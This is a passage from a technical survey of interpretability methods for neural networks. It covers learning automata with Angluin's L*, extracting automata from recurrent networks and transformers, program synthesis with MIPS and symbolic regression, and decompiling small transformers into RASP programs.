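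A deterministic finite automaton reads a word letter by letter and accepts or rejects it at the end. It has a finite set of states Q, an alphabet Σ, a start state q₀, a set F of accepting states, and a transition function δ, which gives the next state δ(q, σ) for every state q and letter σ. The automaton accepts the word if it finishes in a state in F.

A finite automaton that accepts exactly the words over the letters a and b with an even number of a's needs two states, even and odd. Each a switches between them and each b changes nothing. Even is both the start state and the only accepting state. In this field, a language is a set of words, and a regular language is one that some finite automaton accepts.

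### Angluin's L* algorithm

Dana Angluin's algorithm, L*, learns an unknown regular language from a "teacher" that answers two kinds of query. A membership query asks whether a given word is in the language. An equivalence query asks whether a proposed automaton is correct. If it isn't, the teacher must return a counterexample, a word the automaton misclassifies. *Queries and Concept Learning* (Angluin, 1988) compares these with four other kinds of query.

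L* keeps the answers in an observation table. Each row stands for a word read so far, and each column for an ending to attach to it. The entry is 1 if the combined word is in the language and 0 if it isn't. Two words with different rows must lead to different states, because adding some ending to both puts only one of the combined words in the language.

L* gets "an even number of a's" right at its first attempt, so a slightly harder language shows more of the algorithm. This language contains all words in which the number of a's is a multiple of three. The table starts with one row and one column, both for the empty word ε. The first membership query is for ε, and the answer is 1 because zero is a multiple of three. L* then queries each one-letter extension. The word b gives 1, like ε, but a gives 0, so a must lead to a new state. Its extensions, aa and ab, also give 0. Every extension now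 matches a known state, so L* can construct an automaton. The first a takes this automaton to a rejecting state that it never leaves, so it accepts only words with no a's.

L* submits this automaton as an equivalence query. The teacher rejects it and returns the counterexample aaa, which is in the language. The automaton wrongly sends a and aa to the same state. Adding another a to each gives aa, which is outside the language, and aaa, which is inside it, so L* adds a column for the ending a to separate the two words.

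| Word read so far | Followed by nothing | Followed by a | State |
|---|---|---|---|
| ε | 1 | 0 | first |
| a | 0 | 0 | second |
| aa | 0 | 1 | third (new) |
| b | 1 | 0 | first |
| ab | 0 | 0 | second |
| aaa | 1 | 0 | first |
| aab | 0 | 1 | third |

With the new column, aa no longer matches any known state, so it becomes the third. The resulting automaton counts a's in threes, and the second equivalence query succeeds. The finished table uses only eleven different words.

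Some versions of L* add the counterexample and its prefixes as rows instead. Two words with equal rows can then have different rows when the same letter is appended to both. The course notes *Learning Automata* (2024) fix this by adding a column that starts with that letter. In this example, the added column would be the same one, a.

### One smallest automaton for each language

Two words u and v are equivalent if, for every word w, uw is in the language exactly when vw is. *Active Automata Learning with Advice* (2025) bases its account of L* on the Myhill–Nerode theorem, which states that a language is regular if and only if this relation divides all words into finitely many classes. An automaton for the language must send words from different classes to different states, because it treats words that reach the same state alike from then on. It therefore needs at least one state per class.

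In an automaton with exactly one state per class, the start state must be the class of ε, the letter σ must lead from the class of u to the class of uσ, and the accepting states must be the classes whose words are in the language. Two smallest automata for the same language can therefore differ only in the names of their states.

This removes the kind of ambiguity we had with scanning and sorting by discarding information. For example, a network that counts a's in sixes and accepts when the remainder is zero or three has the three-state automaton above as its smallest automaton, and so does a network that counts in threes.

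A correct automaton still shows which distinctions a recurrent network's hidden state has to preserve. If two words left the network in exactly the same hidden state, it would treat every continuation of them alike, so words from different classes must leave it in different hidden states. The automaton does not show how the network stores these distinctions or what else it stores. *Algorithm Development in Neural Networks* (2025) uses the same property to read an automaton directly from a small network's hidden states, merging input sequences that produce the same state.

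### Why the questions matter

A whole regular language has a unique smallest automaton, but a finite sample of labelled words fits infinitely many languages. Gold showed in 1978 that finding the smallest automaton that fits a sample is NP-hard, so no known method solves every case in polynomial time, and most computer scientists doubt that one exists. With both membership and equivalence queries, L* takes time polynomial in the number of states of the smallest automaton and the length of the longest counterexample. Each failed equivalence query reveals at least one new state, and states with different rows are distinct, so if the smallest automaton has n states, at most n − 1 equivalence queries can fail.

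Gold's result does not apply to L* because L* gets better information, much of it from equivalence queries. For example, suppose a language contains only one word, a password of twenty a's and b's. With membership queries alone, the learner might have to try more than a million words. If it can instead propose the automaton that rejects everything, the teacher must return the password as a counterexample. A neural network can answer membership queries almost instantly, but it cannot answer the equivalence queries on which L*'s guarantee depends.

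### A network as the teacher

In *Extracting Automata from Recurrent Neural Networks Using Queries and Counterexamples* (2017), Weiss, Goldberg and Yahav used the network's hidden states to build a substitute for the equivalence query. Earlier methods had divided the space of hidden states into regions beforehand and treated each region as a state of an automaton. In 1996 Omlin and Giles divided the range of each hidden unit into equal intervals, which worked on networks with eight hidden units. With fifty units, even two intervals per unit give 2⁵⁰ regions. Other researchers used clustering, but had to choose the number of clusters in advance.

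Weiss and colleagues start with a single region and split it only when the evidence requires it. When L* proposes an automaton, their procedure explores the automaton and the partitioned network in parallel, shortest words first, and records which automaton state goes with each region. It looks for two kinds of conflict.

The simpler kind of conflict is a word that the network accepts and the automaton rejects, or the reverse, and this word goes back to L* as a counterexample. The other kind arises when two words, w₁ and w₂, land in the same region but in different states of the automaton. L* always proposes a smallest automaton, so some ending s must be accepted from one of those states and rejected from the other. The procedure runs the network on w₁s and w₂s. If the network disagrees with the automaton on either word, L* gets a counterexample. If they agree on both, the network also distinguishes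 w₁ from w₂, so the region was too coarse. A support vector machine, a standard classifier, then splits the region, and the exploration starts again.

The automaton and the partitioned network are in effect two candidate programs, and wherever they disagree, the network's output determines which is correct. Every counterexample is therefore genuine, so a bad partition cannot add spurious states to the automaton, but it can make the procedure stop too early. To reduce this risk, Weiss and colleagues supply one accepted and one rejected word at the start and make the first split much finer than later ones, dividing the space along up to ten of the hidden numbers.

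### Small automata and unexpected errors

They tested the procedure on GRUs and LSTMs, two common recurrent designs. All the networks classified their training words perfectly. The Tomita grammars in the table are seven small languages that researchers often use as benchmarks.

| Training language | Network | Extracted automaton | Time | Agreement with the network |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tomita grammars, up to 5 states | GRU | the exact target, all seven times | under 2 s each | not reported |
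| Random, 10 states, 3 letters | GRU, layer size 100 | 10 or 11 states | 11 s on average | at least 99.9% |
| Random, 10 states, 3 letters | GRU, layer size 50 | 11, 11 and 155 states | 30 s limit | at least 99.8% |
| Balanced brackets among letters | GRU and LSTM | brackets nested up to 8 deep | 400 s limit | 99.98% of training words |
| Digits 1 to 5 in order among letters | LSTM | 118 states | 400 s limit | 100% of training words |
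| Simple JSON lists | GRU | 441 states | 400 s limit | 100% of training words |
| Simple email addresses | LSTM | 134 states | 400 s limit | near chance on training words |

In 36 of 54 runs on random languages, the procedure converged on exactly the language the network was trained on. Given 1,000 seconds on the ten-state networks, the 1996 method produced incomplete automata, often with more than 60,000 states.

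An automaton can have perfect fidelity to a network on the training and test words and still misdescribe the network, as the digits language shows. Words in this language contain the digits 1 to 5 in order, with letters scattered among them. After 9.5 seconds, L* proposed the correct automaton for the language. It agreed with the network on all 20,000 training words and all 2,000 test words, because the network had classified them all correctly. After another 85 seconds of searching, the procedure found that the network also accepts aca11, which has no 2, 3, 4 or 5, and it went on to find more such errors.

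The email network also had perfect training and test scores, yet it accepts 25.net and 2hs.net, neither of which contains an @ sign. Each took under four seconds to find. Random sampling found no counterexample in 400 seconds, apart from the one supplied at the start. The JSON network accepts a list that opens with a bracket and never closes it.

The extraction failed for the email network, but the search for errors succeeded. The 134-state automaton is useless as an explanation, whereas anyone can run the network and confirm that it misclassifies 25.net. Weiss and colleagues suspect that no small automaton could describe what this network had learned.

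### When the check accepts too early

Weiss and colleagues point out that a successful check does not prove the automaton equivalent to the network. In one experiment, the procedure accepted a two-state automaton for an LSTM trained on a five-state language. They report only the average agreement between automaton and network for a group of three networks that included this one, about 93 per cent on random words and 91 per cent on training words. If the other two automata matched their networks perfectly, the two-state automaton matched its network on about four in five random words and fewer than three in four training words.

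*Extracting Moore Machines from Transformers using Queries and Counterexamples* (Adriaensen and Maene, 2024) provides a clearer case. A Moore machine is a finite automaton that attaches an output label to each state, whereas an ordinary automaton labels each state only as accept or reject. The paper applies the procedure to one-layer transformers, using the numbers just before the final output step in place of a recurrent network's hidden state. The training words were 32 symbols long and the test words were 100.

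One of the languages tested was parity, the words with an odd number of ones. The transformers did not learn it properly. On average they made their first mistake after about 17 symbols, and were right only 46 per cent of the time on the last ten positions of the test words. Yet in two of three runs the procedure returned exactly the two-state parity machine, so someone who saw only that machine would wrongly conclude that the transformer had learned parity. The extracted machines agreed with the transformers on about half of those late positions, which is no better than guessing between two states. The procedure explores short words first, where the transformers do compute parity, and it can stop before it reaches a word long enough to reveal the failure.

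Adriaensen and Maene also trained transformers only on words from the target language. For the language of words made up entirely of ones, this meant the training data contained no zeros. The transformers got nothing right on the last ten positions of the test words, and the extracted machines matched the transformers perfectly. Both lacked the rejecting state that a zero should lead to, so the machines faithfully described networks that had learned the wrong language.

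A better equivalence check would help, but no general method can always be right. *Recurrent Neural Networks as Weighted Language Recognizers* (2017) proves that the equivalence of two recurrent networks is undecidable. According to *On Computability, Learnability and Extractability of Finite State Machines* (2020), the equivalence of a recurrent language model and a finite automaton is also undecidable, and even comparing them only on words of bounded length is EXP-hard, so it takes exponential time in the worst case. The undecidability results concern idealised networks with unlimited precision. On a real computer, a network with a hundred 32-bit hidden numbers has at most 2³²⁰⁰ hidden states, so an exhaustive comparison is possible in principle but would take far too long.

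### Brackets and large alphabets

The procedure assumes that some reasonably small automaton describes the network. Balanced brackets violate this assumption, because an automaton needs a separate state for every depth of nesting and has only finitely many states. In the experiments, L* proposed automata that handled brackets to some fixed depth, and each new counterexample typically added one level. With the GRU, this pattern stopped after depth eight, when the procedure found an unbalanced word that the network accepts. The next automaton no longer described balanced brackets to any depth, because the GRU had not learned the intended language. With the LSTM, time ran out while L* was processing its last counterexample. *Distance and Equivalence between Finite State Machines and Recurrent Neural Networks* (2020) cites results that, with finite precision, LSTMs can simulate machines with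 counters and GRUs cannot, so a finite automaton is a riskier guess for an LSTM than for a GRU. Slides by Weiss (2021) list a later method by Yellin and Weiss that runs L* first and then looks for patterns from which to build a context-free grammar, which can express nesting to any depth.

Large alphabets also make extraction harder. L* has to try every letter from every state, so a 100-state automaton over a language model's vocabulary of 50,000 tokens would need about five million rows. Alphabet size matters even in small experiments. Weiss and colleagues trained LSTMs with layers of size 50 on five-state languages. When the alphabet had three letters, they extracted automata of five or six states in about three seconds. With five letters, all three runs hit the 30-second limit and produced automata of 59 to 115 states. Those larger automata still agreed with their networks on over 99.7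 per cent of sampled words, so the extra states mostly describe rare exceptions.

Slimi, Le Gall and Lemesle (2025), in *Passive Learning of Lattice Automata from Recurrent Neural Networks*, learn lattice automata from recorded runs of the network. These automata can handle very large and even infinite alphabets, such as inputs made of decimal numbers. Learning from recorded runs avoids asking the network about every letter, but the learner also can't ask about the words that matter most.

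### Language models, transformers and agents

A language model returns probabilities for the next token, so the observation table can no longer hold only zeros and ones. Weiss, Goldberg and Yahav, in *Learning Deterministic Weighted Automata with Queries and Counterexamples*, fill the table with conditional probabilities and treat two rows as equal if they differ by less than a set tolerance. This weakens the earlier guarantee of a unique answer, because the first row can be close enough to the second, and the second to the third, while the first and third are too far apart. The number of states can therefore depend on which rows the algorithm merges first. Okudono and colleagues, in *Weighted Automata Extraction from Recurrent Neural Networks via Regression on State Spaces*, focus on the equivalence query and use regression on the hidden states to decide which possible counterexamples to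 try first.

Researchers also disagree about where to look for a transformer's states. *Automata Extraction from Transformers* (2024) describes training a recurrent network to imitate the transformer and then extracting an automaton from the recurrent network. The automata were nearly always right for languages that the transformer had mastered and about 90 per cent accurate for those it had learned imperfectly. Adriaensen and Maene consider the recurrent network unnecessary, and object that the automaton's states then correspond to its hidden states instead of the transformer's. Their objection matters most to anyone who wants to use the automaton to understand the transformer's internals.

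Agarwal, Faizi and colleagues (2026), in *From Transformers to Weighted Automata*, propose a method that does not depend on a trained imitation. A weighted automaton has a number on each transition. It multiplies the numbers along each path and adds the products, so it can assign a probability to a word. They first show that a specially built recurrent network can compute a single layer of attention by keeping two running totals, one for the weighted sum and one for the weights. The network needs the last token's query vector before it starts reading, so it is more a way to compute attention than a description of a machine that reads from left to right.

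They then fill an observation table, this time with every word up to some length as both a row and a column. The entry in row p and column s is the network's output on p followed by s. In a table with words of every length, the number of different rows gives the number of states in an ordinary automaton. The number of states in a weighted automaton is given by the table's rank, which is the size of the largest set of rows in which no row is a weighted sum of the others. With 50,000 tokens and words of at most two tokens, the table would have about 2.5 billion rows and as many columns. Agarwal and colleagues acknowledge that this size has kept them from trying the method on real transformers.

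Other recent work applies automata to what a system does over many steps. *Emergent Neural Automaton Policies* (2026) adapts L* to recordings that pair a robot's visual input with its movements. *Automata from Agent Traces* (2026) takes milliseconds to build small state machines from logs of language-model agents, and uses them to predict an agent's next step, anticipate failures and stop runs early. These machines link one step to another when the second directly followed the first in a log. They are learned from positive examples only, so a missing link may mean that the agent would never follow the first step with the second, or only that the logs don't include a case where it did.

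## From a recurrent network's hidden state to Python code

An automaton with a hundred states is hard to read, and some tasks suit automata badly. For example, an automaton that keeps a running total needs a separate state for every possible total, whereas a programmer would write one line of code. In early 2024, Michaud and colleagues published MIPS (mechanistic-interpretability-based program synthesis), which reads the states directly from a recurrent network, without using queries as L* does, and looks for integers or bits that the states might represent. If it finds them, a short formula can replace the list of transitions.

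### Training the smallest network that works

In the published experiments, MIPS trained its own network for each task. The network has the usual recurrent form, hₜ = f(hₜ₋₁, xₜ) and yₜ = g(hₜ), where f and g are small feed-forward networks. Its size is set by five integers, which are the number of values in the hidden state and the width and depth of f and of g. MIPS ranks the about 75 million allowed combinations from simple to complex. At each size it tries, it trains five networks from different random weights. It moves up the ranking in growing jumps until one network gets every answer right on a test batch of 65,536 samples, then works back down by repeated halving to look for a smaller one.

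The network sizes the search finds are often informative. To return the number from k steps earlier, a network has to store that number and every number since, and the search found networks with exactly k + 1 hidden numbers. Sixteen of the 62 tasks needed only one hidden number, and the most demanding task needed 81. But a larger network might do the same task differently, so a program extracted from the smallest one is weak evidence about how larger ones work.

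### One network in many coordinate systems

Even a tiny trained network usually has weights that look random. Suppose a network must return the sum of the last two numbers, p and q. Its hidden state could hold p and q, or p + q and p − q, or any other pair of combinations from which the rest of the network can recover the sum. Because training starts from random weights, it is unlikely to produce a simple pair such as p and q.

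If the update is linear, hₜ = Whₜ₋₁ + Vxₜ + b, we can describe all these variants with an invertible matrix A. Setting h′ = Ah gives

h′ₜ = AWA⁻¹h′ₜ₋₁ + AVxₜ + Ab

which has the same form as before with different weights. If the output network starts by computing Uh, it can compute UA⁻¹h′ instead and get the same result. Every choice of A therefore gives a network with different weights and identical outputs.

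MIPS uses this freedom to put each network into a standard form. It first rescales the hidden states so that they vary equally in all directions, which makes the next step, converting W to Jordan normal form, more numerically stable. This form has the eigenvalues of W on the diagonal, zeros or ones just above it, and zeros elsewhere. W and AWA⁻¹ have the same Jordan normal form, apart from the order of its blocks, so networks that differ only by A end up with the same matrix. MIPS then simplifies how the input enters the hidden state, using changes of coordinates that leave this matrix unchanged. Next, it moves any constants it can into the output network. Finally, it rounds any weight within 0.01 of an integer to that integer.

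The conversion has to tolerate small errors in the weights. A matrix with rows (0, 1) and (0, 0) is already in Jordan normal form, but if training leaves 0.0001 in the bottom left corner, the eigenvalues become 0.01 and −0.01 and the exact Jordan form becomes diagonal. MIPS treats sufficiently small deviations as zero when it chooses the coordinates.

Michaud and colleagues show the effect of the standard form on a network that adds up the last five numbers. Without it, the program mixes its five variables together in lines such as `next_b = b-c-d-e+x+480`. With it, each variable passes its value to the next, and the output is `a+b+c+d+e`. Both programs return the same sums, but the second is much easier to read.

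### From four clusters to a carry bit

For binary addition, the network reads two numbers one digit at a time, starting with the least significant. Its hidden state consists of two values, so each state is a point in a plane. Michaud and colleagues plotted 10,000 of these points and found four tight clusters at the corners of a parallelogram.

*Algorithm Development in Neural Networks* explains that the network is a finite state machine once every transition from the hidden states found so far leads to one already found. MIPS treats each cluster as one state. Four states can encode two bits, but the clusters have no labels, so MIPS tries all 24 ways of assigning 00, 01, 10 and 11 to them and keeps the one that gives the shortest program. In that assignment, one bit is the digit just written and the other is the carry. The transition table then reduces to four rows.

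| Ones among the carry and the two new digits | Digit written | New carry |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 1 | 1 | 0 |
| 2 | 0 | 1 |
| 3 | 1 | 1 |

Any table of bits has at least one formula, a list of all the combinations that give 1, joined by "or". When the order of the bits makes no difference, MIPS also tries formulas in their sum, and it returns the shortest correct formula. The core of the printed program is

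```
next_a = b ^ c ^ d
next_b = b+c+d>1
```

where a is the digit written, b is the carry, c and d are the new digits, and ^ gives 1 for an odd number of ones. A ready-made template supplies the loop. To add 3 and 3, the program reads 1 and 1, writes 0 and carries 1. It reads 1 and 1 again, writes 1 and carries 1, then reads two zeros and writes 1. The digits 0, 1, 1 make 6 when the least significant comes first. This is the ripple-carry adder, the school method of addition in base two.

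A change of coordinates moves the four clusters around the plane but doesn't change the transitions between them. MIPS therefore tries the same 24 programs for every such network and picks the same shortest one. But trying every assignment soon takes a lot of computation, since three bits have 40,320 (8!) assignments and four bits have about 21 trillion (16!). This may be why MIPS solved the parity of the last three bits and failed on the last four.

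### Integers on a skewed grid

In tasks with larger numbers, the hidden states often lie on a stretched, slanted grid with many gaps, because many combinations never occur in training. To recover the integers, Michaud and colleagues use a method they call an integer autoencoder, which looks for a matrix A, an offset b and integer vectors kᵢ such that each hidden state hᵢ equals Akᵢ + b. For example, if the hidden state is a single number that takes the values 1.7, 3.2, 6.2 and 7.7, every gap is a multiple of 1.5, so the values can be written as 1.5k + 0.2, where k is 1, 2, 4 or 5.

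The method finds the 1.5 with Euclid's algorithm for the greatest common divisor, stopping when the remainder is small instead of exactly zero. With more hidden numbers, it applies the algorithm to the areas or volumes of cells formed by the points. It tries many tolerances and keeps the grid that gives the shortest description of the data. If the update is linear, the method can take a shortcut, because the grid's directions are V, WV, W²V and so on. For the task of summing the last two numbers, only V and WV differ noticeably from zero.

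A grid can be numbered in more than one way, since we can start counting from a different point or reverse a direction. For example, the published program for the sum of the last two numbers stores 99 − x where a person would store x. It computes its output as −b + x + 99, where b is the value stored at the previous step. Since b is 99 minus the previous number, the 99s cancel and leave the sum. Two networks with the same algorithm may therefore yield programs with different constants, and a reader needs a little algebra to see that the programs are equivalent.

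Once MIPS has a table of integers, it uses symbolic regression, which searches for both the operations and the constants of a formula that fits the table. This is program synthesis in a language without loops. If the function is linear, ordinary regression with rounded coefficients is enough. Otherwise, MIPS enumerates formulas of up to six symbols with a solver from AI Feynman, an earlier symbolic regression program. The operations include adding or subtracting one, negation, absolute value, a test for zero, addition, subtraction, multiplication and remainder. The search stops at the first formula that fits 100 rows. If it finds none within its budget, MIPS inserts the formula "a", and the resulting program runs but gives wrong answers.

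Recording the hidden states makes this search much smaller. *SymTorch* (Tan, Soubki and Cranmer, 2026) explains the reduction for two nested functions. If each function has N candidates, fitting both at once means considering N² combinations, while fitting them separately means considering 2N candidates. If N is 1,000, that is 2,000 instead of a million. *SymTorch* builds on PySR, another symbolic regression program, which evolves a population of formulas by mutation and crossover and keeps the most accurate one at each level of complexity. The user can then decide how much accuracy to give up for a simpler formula.

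### Sixty-two tasks

Michaud and colleagues wrote 62 tasks by hand, each turning one or two lists of 10 or 20 integers into a new list. They left out any task that their networks failed to learn, to test extraction rather than training. MIPS solved 32 of the 62. The journal version, published in *Entropy* in December 2024, names the part of MIPS responsible for each task.

| Source of the formulas | Tasks | Solved | A success | A failure |
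|---|---|---|---|---|
| Linear regression | 18 | 17 | sum of the last seven numbers | motion in a magnetic field |
| Boolean formulas | 15 | 10 | binary addition | parity of the last four bits |
| Search over integer formulas | 27 | 5 | running total modulo 3 | largest number so far |
| None expected to work | 2 | 0 | – | palindromes |

Over half of the successes are linear, and the search over non-linear integer formulas mostly failed. Michaud and colleagues identify two main causes of failure. In some networks the hidden states are noisy or distorted, so a few entries in the table are wrong. A person could still recognise |current| − |previous| from its table, but the search requires an exact fit. Other networks, such as those that find the most frequent number so far, use continuous quantities, so no grid exists.

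The search language may explain other failures, such as the one on finding the largest number so far, the scan from the earlier example. The network that learned this task has a single hidden number, but the usual formula for the larger of a and b using an absolute value, (a + b + |a − b|)/2, needs more than six symbols and a division operation, which the language lacks. The language probably doesn't explain the failures on running totals modulo 4 to 8, since (a + b) % 4 is no longer than the formula that worked for modulo 3.

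GPT-4 Turbo, then OpenAI's latest model, solved 30 of the tasks. Both systems solved 19, only MIPS solved 13, only GPT-4 solved 11, and neither solved the other 19. For each task, GPT-4 received one input list and one output list of ten numbers each, and instructions to find a formula, turn it into Python and test it. It had three attempts at each task, and one success was enough. MIPS trained its networks for at least 10,000 steps on batches of 4,096 examples, so it had far more evidence about each task.

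GPT-4's results also look rather erratic. It solved sums of the last four, five, six and seven numbers but not of the last two or three, and addition in base 6 but not in bases 3, 4, 5 or 7. Different examples or a few more attempts might have changed the total. Language models have improved so much at coding since January 2024 that the figure of 30 is now only of historical interest. Michaud and colleagues said at the time that their benchmark could never show MIPS to be better than language models, only that it could solve some tasks on which a language model failed. Because GPT-4 never saw a network, its programs were guesses about the task rather than explanations of how a network performed it.

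### Solving the task and describing the network

A task counted as solved if the program got every answer right. This tests whether the program is correct, not whether it matches the network. The network had also got every answer right on at least one test batch, so the two agree at least on that batch. They could still disagree on longer lists. Suppose a network keeps a running total but multiplies the stored value by 0.9999 at each step. On a list of ten 99s it returns about 989.55, which rounds to the correct 990. On a thousand 99s it returns about 94,200 instead of 99,000. MIPS would round the weight to 1 and produce code that is right on both lists.

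Michaud and colleagues also translated the binary addition program into Dafny, a language for writing programs along with proofs about them, and proved that the program correctly adds any two ten-bit numbers. The proof covers the program, not the network. There are only 2²⁰ pairs of ten-bit numbers, about a million, so running the network on all of them would have shown whether it always agrees with the program.

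There is better evidence that the program's variables correspond to something in the network. A recurrent network's future behaviour depends only on its hidden state and the remaining inputs. If all the hidden states fall into four clusters, and the table gives the right next cluster for every input, then the program and the network go through matching states. Fitting a program to outputs alone would not show this. The evidence does not extend to the formula for a single step, because that is the shortest formula MIPS found for the table, and f may compute the same table in some other way.

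The published program for bitwise AND shows that MIPS can capture information the task doesn't require. Outputting 1 when both new digits are 1 needs only two states, but the program has four. After a pair of unlike digits, one of its bits records whether the previous pair was two zeros, which never affects the output. L* would have merged the extra states. If the clusters are real, the network's hidden state retains this unused information, and the four-state program describes the network better than a two-state one would.

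Michaud and colleagues report no interventions, such as moving the hidden state from a cluster without a carry to one with a carry and checking that the next digit changes. *Emergent Symbol-like Number Variables in Artificial Neural Networks* (2025) reports similar tests on recurrent networks that count. One candidate program keeps a single count that goes up and then down, and a variable for the current phase. Another keeps two counts that only go up. In one set of networks, interventions matched the first program better. In another, they matched the variables of both programs more than 95 per cent of the time, which is possible because the single count is the difference between the other two.

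An earlier method clearly shows the gap between task and network. Kobayashi, Sekiyama and colleagues (2021), in *Toward Neural-Network-Guided Program Synthesis and Verification*, trained a network with eight hidden units to output 1 when 4x₁ + x₂ > 0 and 2x₁ + 3x₂ + 9 < 0. In four of the units, the two weights and the constant were roughly in the ratio 2:3:9 (for instance 4.04, 6.06 and 18.18). In the other four, the ratio was about 4:1:0. Both inequalities could therefore be read from the hidden units, except for their direction. To combine them, Kobayashi and colleagues ignored the later layers and applied a standard method for Boolean formulas to the labelled examples. One of their reasons was that this reduced the concern about overfitting. That is sensible for someone who wants the right formula, but if the network has overfitted, the formula leaves out the behaviour peculiar to that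 network.

### Continuous states, larger networks and transformers

Few researchers seem to have built directly on MIPS, but work on fitting formulas to parts of networks began earlier and has continued. In 2020 Miles Cranmer and colleagues trained graph networks on the motion of particles. These networks have a separate component for the interaction between two objects, and symbolic regression on that component recovered the known force laws. However, Tan and colleagues cite a 2025 study by Vafa and colleagues of transformers that predicted planetary orbits accurately. The formulas fitted to the transformers' predictions gave a different force law for each sample, and none was Newton's.

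Continuous states also bring back the problem of coordinates, because they allow any invertible A, whereas a grid of integers allows only a limited choice. Tan and colleagues trained a network on the Lorenz system, three equations with chaotic solutions, after hiding its three variables in a larger set of measurements. The formulas they extracted did not match the Lorenz equations, partly because the network had learned its own mixture of the variables and partly because it had learned the dynamics imperfectly. Over 200 new trajectories, the formulas predicted better than the network. As with the racing program, this is evidence against the formulas being a faithful copy of the network.

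The same paper also reports replacing between one and seven of a transformer language model's feed-forward layers with formulas. This made the model 2 to 19 per cent faster but worse at predicting text. Nearly all the decline came from first compressing each layer's inputs and outputs to fewer numbers, rather than from the formulas. But a formula that works on these compressed values can imitate a layer well without making it clear what the layer does.

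*Weights to Code* (Zhang, Bi and colleagues, 2026) is the clearest successor to MIPS. It extracts programs from a transformer designed for the purpose, whose layers pass along a list of separate numbers instead of the usual overlapping mixtures. Each attention head copies one number from one position, and each small feed-forward unit typically takes two numbers and returns one. Lowering a temperature during training turns soft choices into definite ones. The method then checks whether each head copies from a fixed distance back or picks the largest or smallest recent value, and uses PySR to find a formula for each feed-forward unit. It assembles the program by working back from the output. For the parity of the last two bits, the raw code contains constants such as 3.57 and −0.61, and algebra reduces it to x + x′ − 2xx′.

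Zhang and colleagues report that their method reached perfect accuracy on 20 of 24 integer tasks, compared with 21 for MIPS. Its accuracy was 0.99 on binary addition, 0.67 on division by three and 0.02 on motion in a magnetic field. The comparison is loose because some of the tasks counted as MIPS successes, such as finding the larger of the last two numbers, are not among the 62 MIPS tasks. The new method also handled five tasks with continuous values, for which MIPS was not designed, with small errors on each.

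They also altered the network to see how the extracted program would change. To compute the larger of the last two numbers, the network normally learned x′ + ReLU(x − x′), where ReLU replaces negative numbers with zero. When they removed the feed-forward units, an attention head found the larger number and copied it instead. The extracted program showed this new mechanism, even though the network still computed the same function. They acknowledge that the design gives up some expressive power to make extraction possible, and that tasks which carry information along a sequence may need more layers as the sequence grows. An ordinary transformer has no such restrictions, so its weights do not separate as neatly into copying and arithmetic.

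## Programs recovered from transformer weights

Huang, Bakalova and colleagues (2026), in *Discovering Interpretable Algorithms by Decompiling Transformers to RASP*, extract programs from small standard transformers trained in the usual way. They rewrite the whole network as an enormous program that computes the same outputs, then delete as much of it as they can, rather than searching for a program from scratch. They call this decompiling, after the tools that turn machine code back into source code.

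Their target language is a dialect of RASP, which Weiss, Goldberg and Yahav introduced in 2021. Each RASP operation corresponds to a part of a transformer, so a transformer can run any program written in the language. *Tracr* (Lindner, Kramár and colleagues, 2023) presents a compiler that turns such programs into transformer weights, mainly to test interpretability methods on networks whose algorithms are already known. Recovering a program from an arbitrary trained transformer is much harder.

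The dialect, D-RASP, starts with two variables. At each position, `token` is a list with one entry per symbol in the alphabet. The entry for the symbol at that position is 1, and the others are 0. `pos` encodes the position number in the same way. Programs build everything else from four operations.

| Operation | What it computes | Part of the transformer |
|---|---|---|
| select | a score for each pair of positions, α(i, s) = q(i)ᵀ A k(s) | attention scores |
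| aggregate | a weighted average of a variable over the positions so far, with weights from the softmax of the scores | what a head collects |
| element-wise operation | any function of the variables at one position | feed-forward layer |
| project | a matrix times a variable, giving a score for each possible next symbol | output layer |

In the first row, q and k are variables, i is the current position, s is the current position or an earlier one, and A is a matrix in the program. If A is the identity matrix, the score is high when q and k are equal, which D-RASP abbreviates to `k==q`. An identity matrix shifted by one place gives `k==q-1`, which makes a head attend to the previous position. In the original RASP, select returns only true or false, but D-RASP uses numbers and softmax because real attention heads do.

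### The most frequent character

One network reads a string of letters between a start marker and a separator, then has to name the most frequent letter. Its extracted program has three lines:

```
a1 = aggregate(s=[], v=token)
logits1 = project(inp=a1, op=(inp==out))
prediction = softmax(logits1)
```

The empty brackets mean there are no scores, so the first line takes a plain average. Suppose the string is "bab". At the separator, the network has read five symbols, including the two markers, so the average of `token` is 0.4 for b, 0.2 for a and 0.2 for each marker. The second line multiplies the letters' shares by 10,000 and ignores the markers, which gives scores of 4,000 for b and 2,000 for a. The softmax then puts almost all the probability on b.

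The same three lines work for a string of any length. If two letters tie, the program gives them equal scores and so doesn't predict which one the network would choose. In a version of the task with only zeros and ones, Huang and colleagues left ties out of the data. The network was right on 98.4 per cent of strings with more than 100 letters. The program was right on nearly all its test strings and agreed with the network on 99 per cent of them, so it doesn't reproduce some of the network's few mistakes.

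### Copying a list without repeats

Another network reads a list of different numbers and has to write it out again after the separator. Its program selects and aggregates twice. In the first round, every position looks at the one before it and stores the symbol it finds there. In the second, every position looks for a position whose stored symbol equals its own current symbol, and retrieves the number at that position. With the list 7, 3, 9, this gives:

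| Symbol read | start | 7 | 3 | 9 | separator | 7 | 3 | 9 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stored symbol (the one before) | – | start | 7 | 3 | 9 | separator | 7 | 3 |
| Next symbol written | – | – | – | – | 7 | 3 | 9 | end |

At the separator, a special rule selects the number that follows the start marker, which is 7. The network outputs 7 and takes it as its next input. The position that stored a 7 holds the 3, so the network outputs 3 next, and then 9 in the same way. After the final 9, the only position that stored a 9 holds the separator, so there is no number to copy and a constant bias toward the end marker determines the output.

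Researchers had already found this pattern by hand in language models, where they call the second step an induction head. The program also shows why the numbers have to be different. In the list 7, 3, 7, 9, two positions store a 7, so after writing 7 the program would retrieve a mixture of 3 and 9.

The program copied nearly every test list correctly but matched the network on only 94 per cent. That is oddly low, because the network was right more than 99 per cent of the time, so the two should nearly always agree.

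### Sorting and counting brackets

The sorting program gives the highest attention scores to numbers slightly larger than the current one. Given the list 10, 15, 4, 9, it writes the smallest number, 4, after the separator. From 4 it attends mostly to 9, from 9 to 10, and from 10 to 15. When no larger number exists, the attention spreads out, and a feed-forward operation turns this spread into the end marker. The network repeatedly looks up the next number, so it doesn't need to store a sorted list.

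Another program recognises balanced brackets nested up to four deep. It takes a plain average of all the symbols so far, as the most-frequent-character program does, instead of keeping a separate state for each depth like a finite automaton. The average gives each symbol's share of the string. Because the start marker appears exactly once in every string, the current depth is the share of opening brackets minus the share of closing brackets, measured in units of the start marker's share. After "(()", a quarter of the symbols are start markers, half are opening brackets and a quarter are closing brackets, so the depth is one. A feed-forward operation allows another opening bracket if the depth is below four, a closing bracket if it is above zero, and the end of the string if it is exactly zero.

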